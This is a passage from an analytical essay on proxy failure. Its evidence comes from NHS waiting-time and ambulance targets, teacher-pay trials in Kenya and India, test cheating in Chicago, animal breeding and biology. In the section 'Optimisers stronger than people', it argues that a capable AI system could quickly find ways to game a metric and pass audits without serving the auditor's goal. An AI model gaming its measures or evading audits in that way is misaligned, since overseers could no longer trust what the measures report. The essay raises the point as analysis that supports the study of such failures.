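Reported waits fell sharply in England. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares England with the rest of the UK, which had no star ratings. By the end of March 2003, almost nobody in England had officially waited more than 12 months for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

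Waits in England might have been shorter even without targets, so Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared how waits changed in England and in Scotland. Subtracting Scotland's change from England's removes any fixed difference between the countries and any trend they shared. The results differed between published and unpublished data, but in both, the English regime reduced the share of patients who waited a long time.

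Patient surveys provide a separate check on official waiting figures for emergency departments, where the limit was four hours. In 2002/03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially dealt with 90% of patients in time, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they had been dealt with within four hours. Two years later, the official figure was 96% and the survey figure 77%. The gap is large, though patients may misremember how long they waited. Since the survey figure also rose by eight points, at least some of the improvement was probably real.

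One hospital met its waiting-time limit for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no limit. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The target made these patients worse off through the kind of trade-off that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, because new and returning patients competed for the same appointments. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine, or how much unmeasured care got worse.

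### The four-hour rule and deaths

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked for two kinds of such harm in emergency departments: "effort substitution", where staff neglect unmeasured work, and "gaming", where staff make measured performance look better than it is. Using data from all 155 hospital trusts, they found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of the distortions critics had predicted. This is important evidence against the idea that strong pressure always does damage, but it can't rule out distortions that nobody had predicted.

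In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), Gruber, Hoe and Stoye later found a distortion in individual patients' records. They studied 24.7 million emergency visits between April 2011 and March 2013. By then, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of patients within four hours. A hospital that missed this target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, roughly twice what it earned from an average patient.

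The number of patients leaving the department spiked just before four hours. Every hospital faced the rule, and there were no systematic records from before it, so the researchers had no comparison group. They fitted a smooth curve to the numbers of patients who left well before or well after four hours, and used it to estimate how many would have left around the four-hour mark without the rule.

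The share of patients whom doctors admitted to a ward also spiked. Part of this is a change in the mix of patients. Those who wait longest tend to be sicker, so moving some of them forward raises the admission rate even if doctors treat every patient exactly as before. If a fraction ρ of the patients who leave just before the limit would have left by then anyway, the rate to expect from the mix alone is

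$$\rho a + (1-\rho)b,$$

where a and b are the admission rates that these patients and the hurried ones would have had without the rule. For example, if a is 35%, b is 50% and one patient in five is hurried, the expected rate is 38%. The actual rate was 4.6 percentage points higher than the mix could explain, an increase of 12%. These extra patients received little additional treatment on the wards, so doctors seem to have admitted them mainly to stop the clock. The government's payments to hospitals for inpatient care rose by about 5%.

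However, deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, among affected patients. After a year, the reduction was about 3%. In the final version of the study, Gruber and colleagues estimate that the rule saved affected patients 21 minutes each.

The shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, appear to have saved lives. The rule shortened waits most for patients with severe conditions, and their deaths fell most, although their admissions rose no more than other patients' did. When wards were crowded, the rule caused fewer extra admissions but prevented about as many deaths. The trade publication HealthExec reports that a separate analysis of more than 5 million patients in England also linked longer waits to more deaths. There was one extra death for every 82 patients admitted 6 to 8 hours after arrival, though patients who wait that long may also differ in other ways.

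The estimate's main weakness is that it assumes the patients whom staff hurried were similar to those who still waited more than four hours. The two groups' ages and the shares who arrived by ambulance suggest that they were. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, so the estimated fall in deaths is, if anything, too small. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that a proxy can distort decisions and still improve the outcome it stands for.

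### Paying teachers in Kenya and India

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a randomised trial in 100 Kenyan primary schools. In 1998 and 1999, a charity offered teachers in 50 of them prizes for their school's average score in district exams. The prizes were worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary, and 24 schools won one. To discourage schools from pushing out weak pupils, the charity gave anyone who missed an exam a very low score.

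By the second year, the schools with prizes were ahead on the prize formula by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 59th percentile. Most of this came from persuading more pupils to sit the exams. The average exam score was 38, with a standard deviation of 12.2, and an absent pupil counted as 12.9 on average across the subjects. Each extra pupil who took the exams therefore added about (38 − 12.9)/12.2 = 2.06 standard deviations to the total. If p is the share of pupils taking the exams and T their average score in standard deviations, then

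$$\text{change in formula} \approx 2.06\,\Delta p + p\,\Delta T.$$

Participation rose by 7 percentage points, which contributed 0.14. Scores rose by 0.14 among the 59% who took the exams, which contributed only 0.08.

The charity also set its own exam, which carried no prizes, and the estimated effect on it was −0.02 (95% confidence interval about −0.14 to 0.11). Teachers were absent as often as before, about a fifth of the time, and set no more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions. The lead on the formula disappeared the year after the prizes stopped. The results look like a plateau, but they could also be a shortfall, because the difference between the effects on the two exams wasn't statistically significant. There was no sign of a reversal.

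Teachers' bonuses worked much better in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The trial covered 500 schools and about 55,000 pupils, according to *Teacher Performance Pay* (2009), an economist's post on the blog Marginal Revolution. Some schools paid bonuses to individual teachers, some to the whole staff, and others received extra resources or nothing. The bonuses depended on how much pupils improved in independently run tests of maths and language. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, found that pupils in the bonus schools improved on conceptual questions as well as mechanical ones, and did better in subjects that earned no bonus. They also did better than pupils in schools that received extra resources of similar value.

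The gains persisted while the bonuses continued. *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011) reports that pupils who spent all five years of primary school under the individual scheme finished 0.54 standard deviations ahead in maths and 0.35 in language.

Glewwe and colleagues caution that better exam technique could also have helped the Indian pupils in the unrewarded subjects, since some questions were multiple choice. As in Kenya, teachers held more preparation sessions and were absent as often as before. But technique alone is unlikely to explain such large gains on conceptual questions.

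The size of the reward probably doesn't explain the difference between the countries. The average Indian bonus was 3% of annual pay, or about 36% of a month's salary, which is within the range of the Kenyan prizes. Kenyan schools competed for a limited number of prizes that depended on the whole school's results, and this may have weakened each teacher's incentive. But India's whole-staff bonuses worked as well as the individual ones in the first year and fell behind only in the second. Nobody has run a trial that varies these features one at a time in both places.

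### Cheating in Chicago

A retest can show whether gains are real. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for Chicago classes where teachers or administrators had probably altered pupils' answer sheets. Such classes tend to have a large jump in scores that disappears the next year, and odd patterns of answers, such as a block of identical correct answers to hard questions. They counted the classes with both signs and subtracted the number expected by chance. Using data on more than 35,000 classes from the 1990s, they estimated that cheating occurred in 3.4% to 5.6% of classes each year, depending on the cut-offs used.

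In 2002, the city let them retest over 100 classes under controlled conditions, a few weeks after the official test. The table gives the average gain since the previous year.

| Classes | Reading: official test → retest | Maths: official test → retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 → 12.6 | 30.0 → 19.3 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 → 7.8 | 17.3 → 6.8 |
| Large gains, ordinary answers | 20.6 → 21.1 | 28.8 → 25.5 |
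| Random sample (both subjects combined) | 14.5 → 12.2 | – |

More than half of the first group's reading gains disappeared. The third group kept nearly all of its gains, so a very large rise in a proxy can be real. The random sample also kept most of its gains, but the retest used the same kind of exam, so it couldn't detect teaching aimed narrowly at that kind of exam. *Teacher Incentives* cites a Kentucky study by Koretz that used a different exam. Scores rose by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined teachers' rewards, but by much less on the other test.

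### Near the threshold

In 1996, Chicago began holding back pupils with low scores and putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. On a strict definition, the average rate of suspected cheating was 1.1% per subject test. In classes one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the rate by 0.43 percentage points and the policy of holding pupils back raised it by about 0.65. Classes one standard deviation above average, which were unlikely to be in a school near the 15% line, showed no significant change.

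Being near a threshold can also lead to real improvement. David Deming and colleagues (2016) followed pupils from Texas high schools of the 1990s into adulthood. The state rated schools partly on exam pass rates. When a school risked the lowest rating, its pupils scored higher in the exams, were more likely to finish a four-year degree, and earned more at 25. When a school was trying to reach one of the higher ratings, there was no overall benefit, and its low-scoring pupils ended up with less education and much lower earnings.

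The lowest-rated schools had so many weak pupils that they had to teach them better to raise their ratings. Schools closer to a higher rating could also move weak pupils into special education, which exempted them from the exam. The policy therefore improved the intended outcome in some schools and worsened it for some pupils in others, and an average over all the schools would have hidden both effects.

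Thresholds also discourage good performers from improving further. English ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and they aimed to meet the target but not exceed it. Some allegedly met it by moving depots from the countryside to towns, which would have left rural patients waiting longer. If next year's requirement depends on this year's result, managers have another reason to hold back. Bevan and Hood call this the ratchet effect and cite evidence of it in the health service's cost targets during the 1990s.

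### Who keeps the record

The ambulance figures were also easy to alter. Trusts classified calls themselves, and the share they counted as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%. The rules were unclear about when timing started. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Those trusts recorded far more responses at eight minutes than just after.

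There was much less sign of tampering in the emergency departments that Gruber and colleagues studied. If staff don't alter the recorded waits, the last digit should be equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9. The digits implied that fewer than 1% of records were wrong. In 2011/12, 23% of hospitals missed the required level by less than two percentage points, which would be strange if they could easily have altered a few records. Hospitals could still game the rule without altering records, for example by admitting patients unnecessarily. Earlier, some had kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of treating them within four hours.

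The opportunity to cheat also mattered in Chicago. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Classes with pupils from several grades were 65% less likely to show cheating, probably because altering two sets of answers is more work. Jacob and Levitt think proper safeguards could greatly reduce this kind of cheating at relatively low cost.

An audit can establish that a number is accurate, but it doesn't make the number a better proxy. In Kenya, outside monitors were present at the exams, and the only known cheating was in one school in the first year. The prizes still had little effect on broader learning, because teachers could raise scores without breaking any rules. In India, where the tests were also independent, the rewarded work seems to have helped with the unrewarded subjects, so honest effort to raise the proxy also served the target.

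Bevan and Hood complain that nobody systematically audited the data behind the star ratings. They recommend independent checks, unannounced visits and some uncertainty about exactly what inspectors will measure, much as drivers may know where the speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on. These measures would make it harder for managers to improve only the measured part of their work.

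### Whether higher stakes cause more distortion

Stronger rewards can make people take a proxy seriously. The eight-minute standard for ambulances dated from 1996, yet in 1999–2000 some trusts met it for only 40% of urgent calls. After it became a key part of the star ratings, even the worst trust reached nearly 70%. Some of that gain was false, but a trust that altered only its records of responses between eight and nine minutes could not have gained 30 points unless it was already narrowly missing the standard on 30% of urgent calls.

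Small stakes can be enough to cause gaming. Chicago closed no elementary schools on probation during the years studied, and holding pupils back had no direct effect on teachers' pay, but cheating in weak classes still rose. Staff in New Zealand also gamed their own emergency waiting-time target, although the sanctions were milder than England's. England's heavy fines of 2011/12, however, coincided with fewer deaths. The size of the reward is therefore a poor guide to whether a proxy will fail, unless we also know what people can do to earn it.

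Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010) suggest in *Incentives and targets in hospital care* that targets may also work where people broadly agree that performance needs to improve, even when the organisation has several goals and performance is hard to measure. England's long waits were an obvious example. This fits the argument from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model that a proxy does most good when it covers something in short supply. It also suggests that a waiting-time limit could become less useful once waits have fallen.

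### How often official targets distort

Bevan and Hood found signs of gaming in 7% to 33% of organisations in the studies they reviewed. The low figure comes from spot checks of waiting lists, in which auditors found deliberate misreporting at 3 of 41 trusts. They found reporting errors at 19, but an error isn't necessarily gaming. The high figure comes from the ambulance trusts. Both figures are the share of organisations that gamed a particular number, so we can't use them to estimate what fraction of official targets fail.

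Methods for detecting cheating also miss many cases. Jacob and Levitt tested theirs by altering answers in real data. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method detected the change only 4% of the time. Even when they corrected six answers for half the class, it detected the change less than 60% of the time. Their estimate of cheating in Chicago is therefore probably too low.

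A better estimate of cheating would still not measure proxy failure. The Kenyan schools cheated very little but their pupils gained little broad learning, and fewer patients died in English hospitals even though the hospitals admitted patients to meet the time limit. These studies mostly concern controversial, high-stakes schemes, which may cause more distortion than ordinary ones, so they also can't show how often official targets cause distortion.

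Glewwe and colleagues summarise earlier, non-experimental research on teacher incentives in richer countries, in which some researchers concluded that the schemes promoted broad learning but many others found gains mostly in the rewarded skills. In Israel, one scheme that rewarded whole schools raised test scores but not results in the school-leaving exam. Another, with larger prizes for individual teachers, raised weak pupils' pass rates in that exam by 7 to 18 percentage points. In this research, gains often seem to fall short of broad learning, but clear harm to pupils is rarer.

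### Optimisers stronger than people

Teachers and managers are slow to find ways to raise a number. In Kenya, schools in the prize programme increased their lead on the prize formula from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second. Some teachers apparently didn't realise until the first prize ceremony that absent pupils had lowered their chances of winning. A capable AI system given the formula could work this out immediately, and might find options that teachers wouldn't think of even after years.

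More careful cheating can be harder to catch. Jacob and Levitt tested a form in which the corrected answers were scattered instead of changed in a block. With six answers corrected for half the class, their detection rate fell to 34%. Bevan and Hood make a similar point about a system for spotting doctors whose patients die unusually often, since a murderer who knew the threshold could stay below it. An optimiser that can predict an audit may learn to pass it without doing what the auditor wants.

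The people in these studies also cared about more than the target. A hospital could meet the four-hour rule most quickly by discharging every patient on arrival, since any discharge within four hours counts as a success. No hospital did this, because doctors want their patients to live and would face other penalties for sending them away. The fall in deaths therefore came from people pursuing the proxy alongside their own medical judgement, so it gives little reason to expect the same result from a system that optimises the four-hour figure alone.

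## Biology, and the claim of one common mechanism

The teachers and hospital managers in the field studies knew which number their superiors were watching. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue that proxies also fail without this knowledge, for example when peahens choose mates or a drug alters the brain. They think one mechanism causes all these failures, and that proxy failure is an inherent risk in any system that pursues a goal. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 20 commentaries and a reply.

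### Regulators, agents and the treadmill

In their scheme, a regulator is anything with an apparent goal, called the target. It pursues the goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy, which is some output or property of the agents. Agents need not be conscious or even active. In Hanoi, the regulator was the colonial government, the agents were the people bringing in rats, and the proxy was the number of tails.

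Regulators need proxies because they usually can't observe the goal directly or foresee every consequence of an action, and because consistent choices require ranking the options on one scale. A proxy comes under pressure to diverge from the goal if agents gain or lose something by their scores and if some ways of raising a score don't serve the goal equally well. Agents will sooner or later find those ways, by cunning or by blind trial and error. John and colleagues expect more complex systems to offer more such ways, but acknowledge that this still needs rigorous testing.

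Pressure on a proxy may not make it fail. The proxy may be so closely tied to the goal that no agent can fake it. Scores may inflate for everyone and still rank the agents correctly. The regulator may also be under selection. For example, a company that pays its sales staff for useless phone calls loses money, so its managers have to fix the bonus or risk bankruptcy.

When agents find a way to game the proxy, the regulator may respond by demanding more of it or adding new requirements. John and colleagues call this the "proxy treadmill". Their best example is early pregnancy. A mother's body ends many pregnancies in which the embryo seems unlikely to survive, and it originally relied on luteinising hormone as a sign of viability. Embryos evolved to produce chorionic gonadotropin, which imitates luteinising hormone. Over several rounds, embryos came to produce far more chorionic gonadotropin,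 and mothers' bodies came to require more. The imitating hormone also came to last longer in the blood.

This is good evidence of escalation, but it doesn't show that the signal became less informative. Doctors still treat slowly rising levels of chorionic gonadotropin as a warning of miscarriage, so the signal has evidently kept some of its value.

The table sets out this case and three others. Dairy breeding is an addition to the article's own examples.

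| Case | Regulator | Agents | Proxy | Target | Is the target measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pregnancy | The mother's body | Embryos | A hormone | Viable offspring | Not over the history of the signal |
| Peacocks | Peahens | Peacocks | The train (long tail) | Fitness of offspring | In part |
| Addiction | Brain circuits that prioritise behaviour | Neural representations of actions | Dopamine signals | Wellbeing or fitness | In some studies |
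| Dairy breeding | Breeders | Cattle | Milk yield | Profit from a healthy herd | Yes |

### Sexual signals

Biologists have long disagreed about whether a peacock's train is a good proxy for his health. One view is that it is an honest signal, because only a healthy male can grow and carry it. Another view goes back to Ronald Fisher's work in 1930. If most peahens prefer long trains, a peahen who mates with a short-trained male will have sons that few peahens want. The preference and the train can then become more extreme together, even if train length is unrelated to health.

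In 1994 Marion Petrie reported an experiment that measured part of the target. She paired peahens with males at random and raised the chicks under the same conditions. Chicks whose fathers had larger eyespots on their trains grew better and were more likely to survive after release into a park, which suggests that the train works as a proxy. But Mariko Takahashi and colleagues watched a free-ranging population in Japan for seven years and reported in 2008 that peahens showed no preference for more elaborate trains. If so, peahens there don't use the train as a proxy. Neither study is evidence of proxy failure, so the peacock is one of the weaker examples in the article.

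Red coloration is a better example. Females of many fish and bird species prefer redder males, and biologists often regard the pigments responsible, called carotenoids, as a reliable sign of health. But some male fish make other red pigments, and some male birds have feather structures that intensify their colour without extra pigment. Colour has therefore become a worse guide to how much carotenoid a male has. John and colleagues give no measurements of whether it has also become a worse guide to the fitness of his offspring.

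Peter Nonacs, an evolutionary biologist, objects that runaway selection isn't a failure, because a peahen's evolutionary goal is to have many grandchildren and attractive sons provide them. John and colleagues reply that no single goal is the correct one, and that a proxy can succeed for an individual while harming the population. If a predator on one island killed every male with an unusually long train, the birds there would waste less energy on display and might be fitter on average than birds on an island without the predator.

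The reply is right that individuals and populations can have conflicting interests. But then whether the same peacock's train is a success or a failure depends on which goal the biologist picks, whereas a school can say what it wants from an exam.

Keith Harris more constructively suggests comparing how quickly different parts of the system change. If males become more efficient at producing a signal faster than they increase their investment in it, even a signal that takes a lot of resources to produce will eventually inflate. The more slowly females change their preferences, the longer they will keep choosing by an inflated signal. Biologists could measure these rates, but Harris notes that nobody has yet modelled what happens when the resources needed to produce a signal fall over time.

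### Dopamine and addiction

Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain that is involved more in wanting something than in enjoying it. An unexpected reward normally comes with a burst of dopamine, which strengthens the neural connections behind the action that led to the reward. Actions that brought rewards in the past then get more of the brain's limited time and attention.

Many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so drug-taking is reinforced whether or not it benefits the person. Repeated use also makes the brain less sensitive to dopamine, so the person needs larger doses and other activities lose their appeal. John and colleagues point out that this happens without deliberate gaming, since neural representations cannot plan.

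Here there is evidence of a reversal. In a 1965 experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy, rats had a short period each day when they could press one lever for food or another for electrical stimulation of a reward pathway in the brain. Some chose the stimulation so often that they starved. Electrical stimulation isn't a drug and doesn't act on dopamine alone, but these rats clearly pursued the proxy and did worse on the target as a result.

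Research on addiction also counts the people who use a drug without becoming dependent, whereas most collections of proxy failures omit the cases where no failure occurred. In 1994, James Anthony and colleagues used a survey of Americans aged 15 to 54 to estimate what share of each drug's users had ever become dependent on it. They estimated 32% for tobacco, 23% for heroin, 17% for cocaine and 15% for alcohol. Most people who tried these drugs therefore did not become dependent, although people who choose to try heroin may differ from those who don't. John and colleagues attribute much of the protection against addiction to self-control and to social and legal constraints.

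Addiction counts as a proxy failure only if the person's real goals differ from what they do. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy treated addiction as rational, so that taking the drug reveals what the addict prefers. On that assumption, the proxy can't fail. The psychiatrist George Ainslie avoids this conclusion in his commentary by proposing that a preference is addictive if it is only temporary, and that a person's real goals are the ones that outlast such preferences. Researchers can test this by asking people what they want at different times.

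Whether a proxy has failed depends on the goal it is judged against. Aspartame activates the tongue's sweetness receptors about 200 times as powerfully as sugar and supplies almost no energy. If the goal is to find nutritious food, sweetness has failed as a proxy, but many people choose aspartame because it tastes sweet and has so few calories.

### Breeding cows for milk

Livestock breeders state what they want and keep records of it, so their work allows a more exact test. Suppose breeders choose parents by milk yield (X) and want to know what will happen to fertility (Y). The chosen parents have yields that average i standard deviations above the herd's. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inherited genetic differences, and r is the correlation between the genetic values for the two traits. The expected change in Y per generation, called the correlated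 response, is

$$CR_Y = i\,h_X h_Y\,r\,\sigma_Y,$$

where σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y. The formula comes from a regression. An animal's expected genetic value for Y rises by $r h_X h_Y \sigma_Y/\sigma_X$ for each unit of measured yield, and the chosen parents are $i\sigma_X$ above average.

In an example with plausible round figures, breeders select the top 20% of animals, so i is 1.40. Milk yield has a standard deviation of 1,000 kg a year and a heritability of 0.3. Fertility is the number of days a cow takes to become pregnant again after calving, with a standard deviation of 60 days and a heritability of 0.04. The genetic correlation between the two is 0.4, so cows with genes for more milk tend to take longer. Each generation then gives 420 kg more milk a year than the last (i h²σ for yield) and takes 3.7 days longer to become pregnant.

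If extra milk earns £0.10 per kg and each extra day costs £3, the breeders gain £42 per cow from the milk and lose £11 from the delay. This shortfall repeats in every generation as long as the figures stay the same, because the formula is linear. A reversal requires something else, such as a cost that rises faster as the delay grows. If the total cost of the delay is £0.20 times the square of the extra days, profit peaks after eight generations and falls below its starting level by the sixteenth.

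In a 1998 review, Wendy Rauw and colleagues collected over 100 references on the undesirable side effects of selecting meat chickens, pigs and dairy cattle for production, including problems with health and reproduction. Their review, like the lists of AI cases, was limited to failures.

Breeders also have a well-tested remedy. In 1943 the geneticist Lanoy Hazel showed how to combine several traits into a selection index, a single score with weights chosen to give the largest expected gain in overall value. With accurate genetic values for both traits, breeders could keep fertility constant and still achieve a fraction $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of the possible gain in yield. In the example that fraction is 92%, so avoiding the side effect would mean giving up only 8% of the possible gain.

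A bull's genetic value is harder to estimate for fertility than for yield, because fertility is much less heritable. Breeders traditionally judged a bull by his daughters' records. To explain half the variation in bulls' genetic values, they need about 12 daughters per bull for yield and about 99 for fertility. The neglected trait is therefore the one that is harder to measure, like the neglected task in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of employment.

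Fertility, lifespan and health had declined over time in Holstein cattle. Adriana García-Ruiz and colleagues reported in 2016 that after American breeders began using DNA tests to estimate genetic values, the yearly genetic change in these traits went from close to zero to large and favourable, and yield improved faster too. The DNA tests also shortened the time between generations, so the better selection index wasn't the only cause of these gains. Still, this is strong evidence that people can repair a proxy while optimising it harder.

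An experiment with hens supports the idea that selection at a higher level can limit proxy failure. Hens in shared cages may injure one another, and choosing the best individual layers does nothing to prevent this. In a study published in 1996, William Muir instead selected or rejected whole families, with each family sharing a cage. Annual mortality fell from 68% to 9%, and eggs per hen more than doubled.

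### Goals without minds

Several commentators accept the resemblance between cases but dispute how John and colleagues explain it. The philosopher Tuomas Pernu thinks talk of goals and agents is misleading because the phenomenon doesn't depend on minds. He would describe both sides as adaptive controllers, which adjust to changing conditions and influence each other through a signal. On this account, an outcome is a failure only from a particular viewpoint. When a person becomes addicted, for instance, the dopamine system is working as it should.

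John and colleagues answer that a controller's target state is just another name for a goal. They also reject Pernu's suggestion that the wider system determines what counts as failure. A market that profits from addictive products is a wider system than any of its customers, but that doesn't make its profits more important than their wellbeing. Their reply is convincing. Pernu says that engineers and biologists mean different things by "adaptive" and that defining it precisely is an open problem, so his framework doesn't yet predict more than theirs.

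Jonathan Bartlett objects that natural selection and deliberate choice are very different processes. A person can take a step that is useless now because it will help later, whereas natural selection removes whatever doesn't work at the time. He adds that selection can eliminate bad proxies but can't create good ones. John and colleagues say they meant only that the two processes have an equivalent function, which is why proxies can fail under both.

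That answer may explain why both can fail, but Bartlett's distinction affects which failures to expect. If an exploit requires several steps and only the last one raises the proxy, a planner can reach it directly. Evolution will probably miss it unless the intermediate steps are harmless or useful for some other reason. An account that treats foresight and mutation as the same kind of search can't predict this difference.

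### Proxies that keep working

The psychologist Bruce Burns asks why heuristics, or mental shortcuts, don't deteriorate in the same way. One heuristic helps doctors decide how to treat heart attack patients by asking at most three yes-or-no questions. The answers are a proxy for something much harder to judge, and they can be wrong. But they don't get worse with use, because the doctors want the same thing as the hospital. Burns concludes that aligning people's goals may sometimes work better than improving the proxy.

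John and colleagues agree about the value of shared goals, but doubt that heuristics belong in their framework because they want a proxy to be a single number. This is a weak reason to exclude heuristics, since a yes-or-no rule can easily be written as a score of 1 or 0. Leaving out a large class of successful proxies also makes failure look more general than it is.

Other commentators propose using several measures. Heather Browning and Walter Veit, for example, argue that animal welfare researchers relied too heavily on signs of stress and overlooked positive experiences, and that a few well-chosen measures would do better. John and colleagues accept that this helps, but note that anyone who uses several measures to make consistent choices is in effect combining them into one score. The dairy index is a combined score that works well.

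### What academia adds

Milind Watve, an independent researcher, complains that the article neglects academia, where he thinks proxy failure has gone further than anywhere else. He describes "proxy complementarity", in which several parties benefit from inflating the same number. A journal benefits from more citations, and its authors benefit from having published in a highly cited journal, so neither has much reason to object to inflated citation counts. John and colleagues welcome the idea and say the pattern may also occur outside academia.

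Jakob Kapeller and colleagues add that a proxy can fail without any feedback making it worse. Academic publishers have profit margins of 20% to 40%, partly because researchers write and review papers for them without payment. Profit is therefore a poor measure of how much publishers contribute to science, and would be one even if nobody tried to exploit it.

In response, John and colleagues distinguish "open" proxy failure, where the proxy was poor for reasons unrelated to its use, from "closed" proxy failure, where optimising the proxy makes it worse. This distinction is probably the most useful result of the exchange, because the two kinds of failure can call for opposite remedies. Relying more on the proxy may still help when the failure is open, but tends to make a closed failure worse. Langevin and colleagues' check on molecular classifiers before optimisation is one way to tell the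 two apart.

### Mechanism or common description

One part of the mechanism is the same across very different fields, and it is mathematical. When somebody selects from existing options, the expected change in the target is

$$\text{strength of selection} \times \frac{\text{Cov(target, proxy)}}{\text{standard deviation of the proxy}}.$$

For the cows, i is the strength of selection and the target is the genetic value for fertility. Choi and colleagues' formula for gently optimising texts has the same first term, with √(2K) in place of i. In both cases, researchers can measure the covariance first and use it to predict the result, as a shared mechanism should allow.

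But this formula doesn't imply John and colleagues' distinctive claim that the proxy will get worse. It also covers only the options that already exist, whereas a teacher can invent a new way to raise marks, an embryo can inherit a new mutation, and a chemist can synthesise a new drug. How soon such options appear and how much harm they do depend on the details of each field. John and colleagues acknowledge that existing models are specific to their fields and that it is unclear what a formal model of the unified mechanism would look like.

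Without such a model, their account fits almost any outcome. If a proxy fails, they can say the pressure caused it, and if it holds, they can say something counterbalanced the pressure. The examples in their main table can't test the account, because all of them are failures.

Some of their ideas do lead to predictions. They expect less failure where regulators are themselves under selection, which fits Muir's hens. They also expect failure to last longer in public institutions, which don't go bankrupt when they rely on misleading proxies. The English emergency departments are a partial counterexample, since deaths fell there under a waiting-time target without any market to correct it. For now, their framework is mainly a common description that helps people notice similar problems in different fields. A fair way to test it would be to take a set of proxies whose results nobody has yet examined,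 rate how easily agents could raise each one without serving the target, and check whether the ratings predict which proxies fail.
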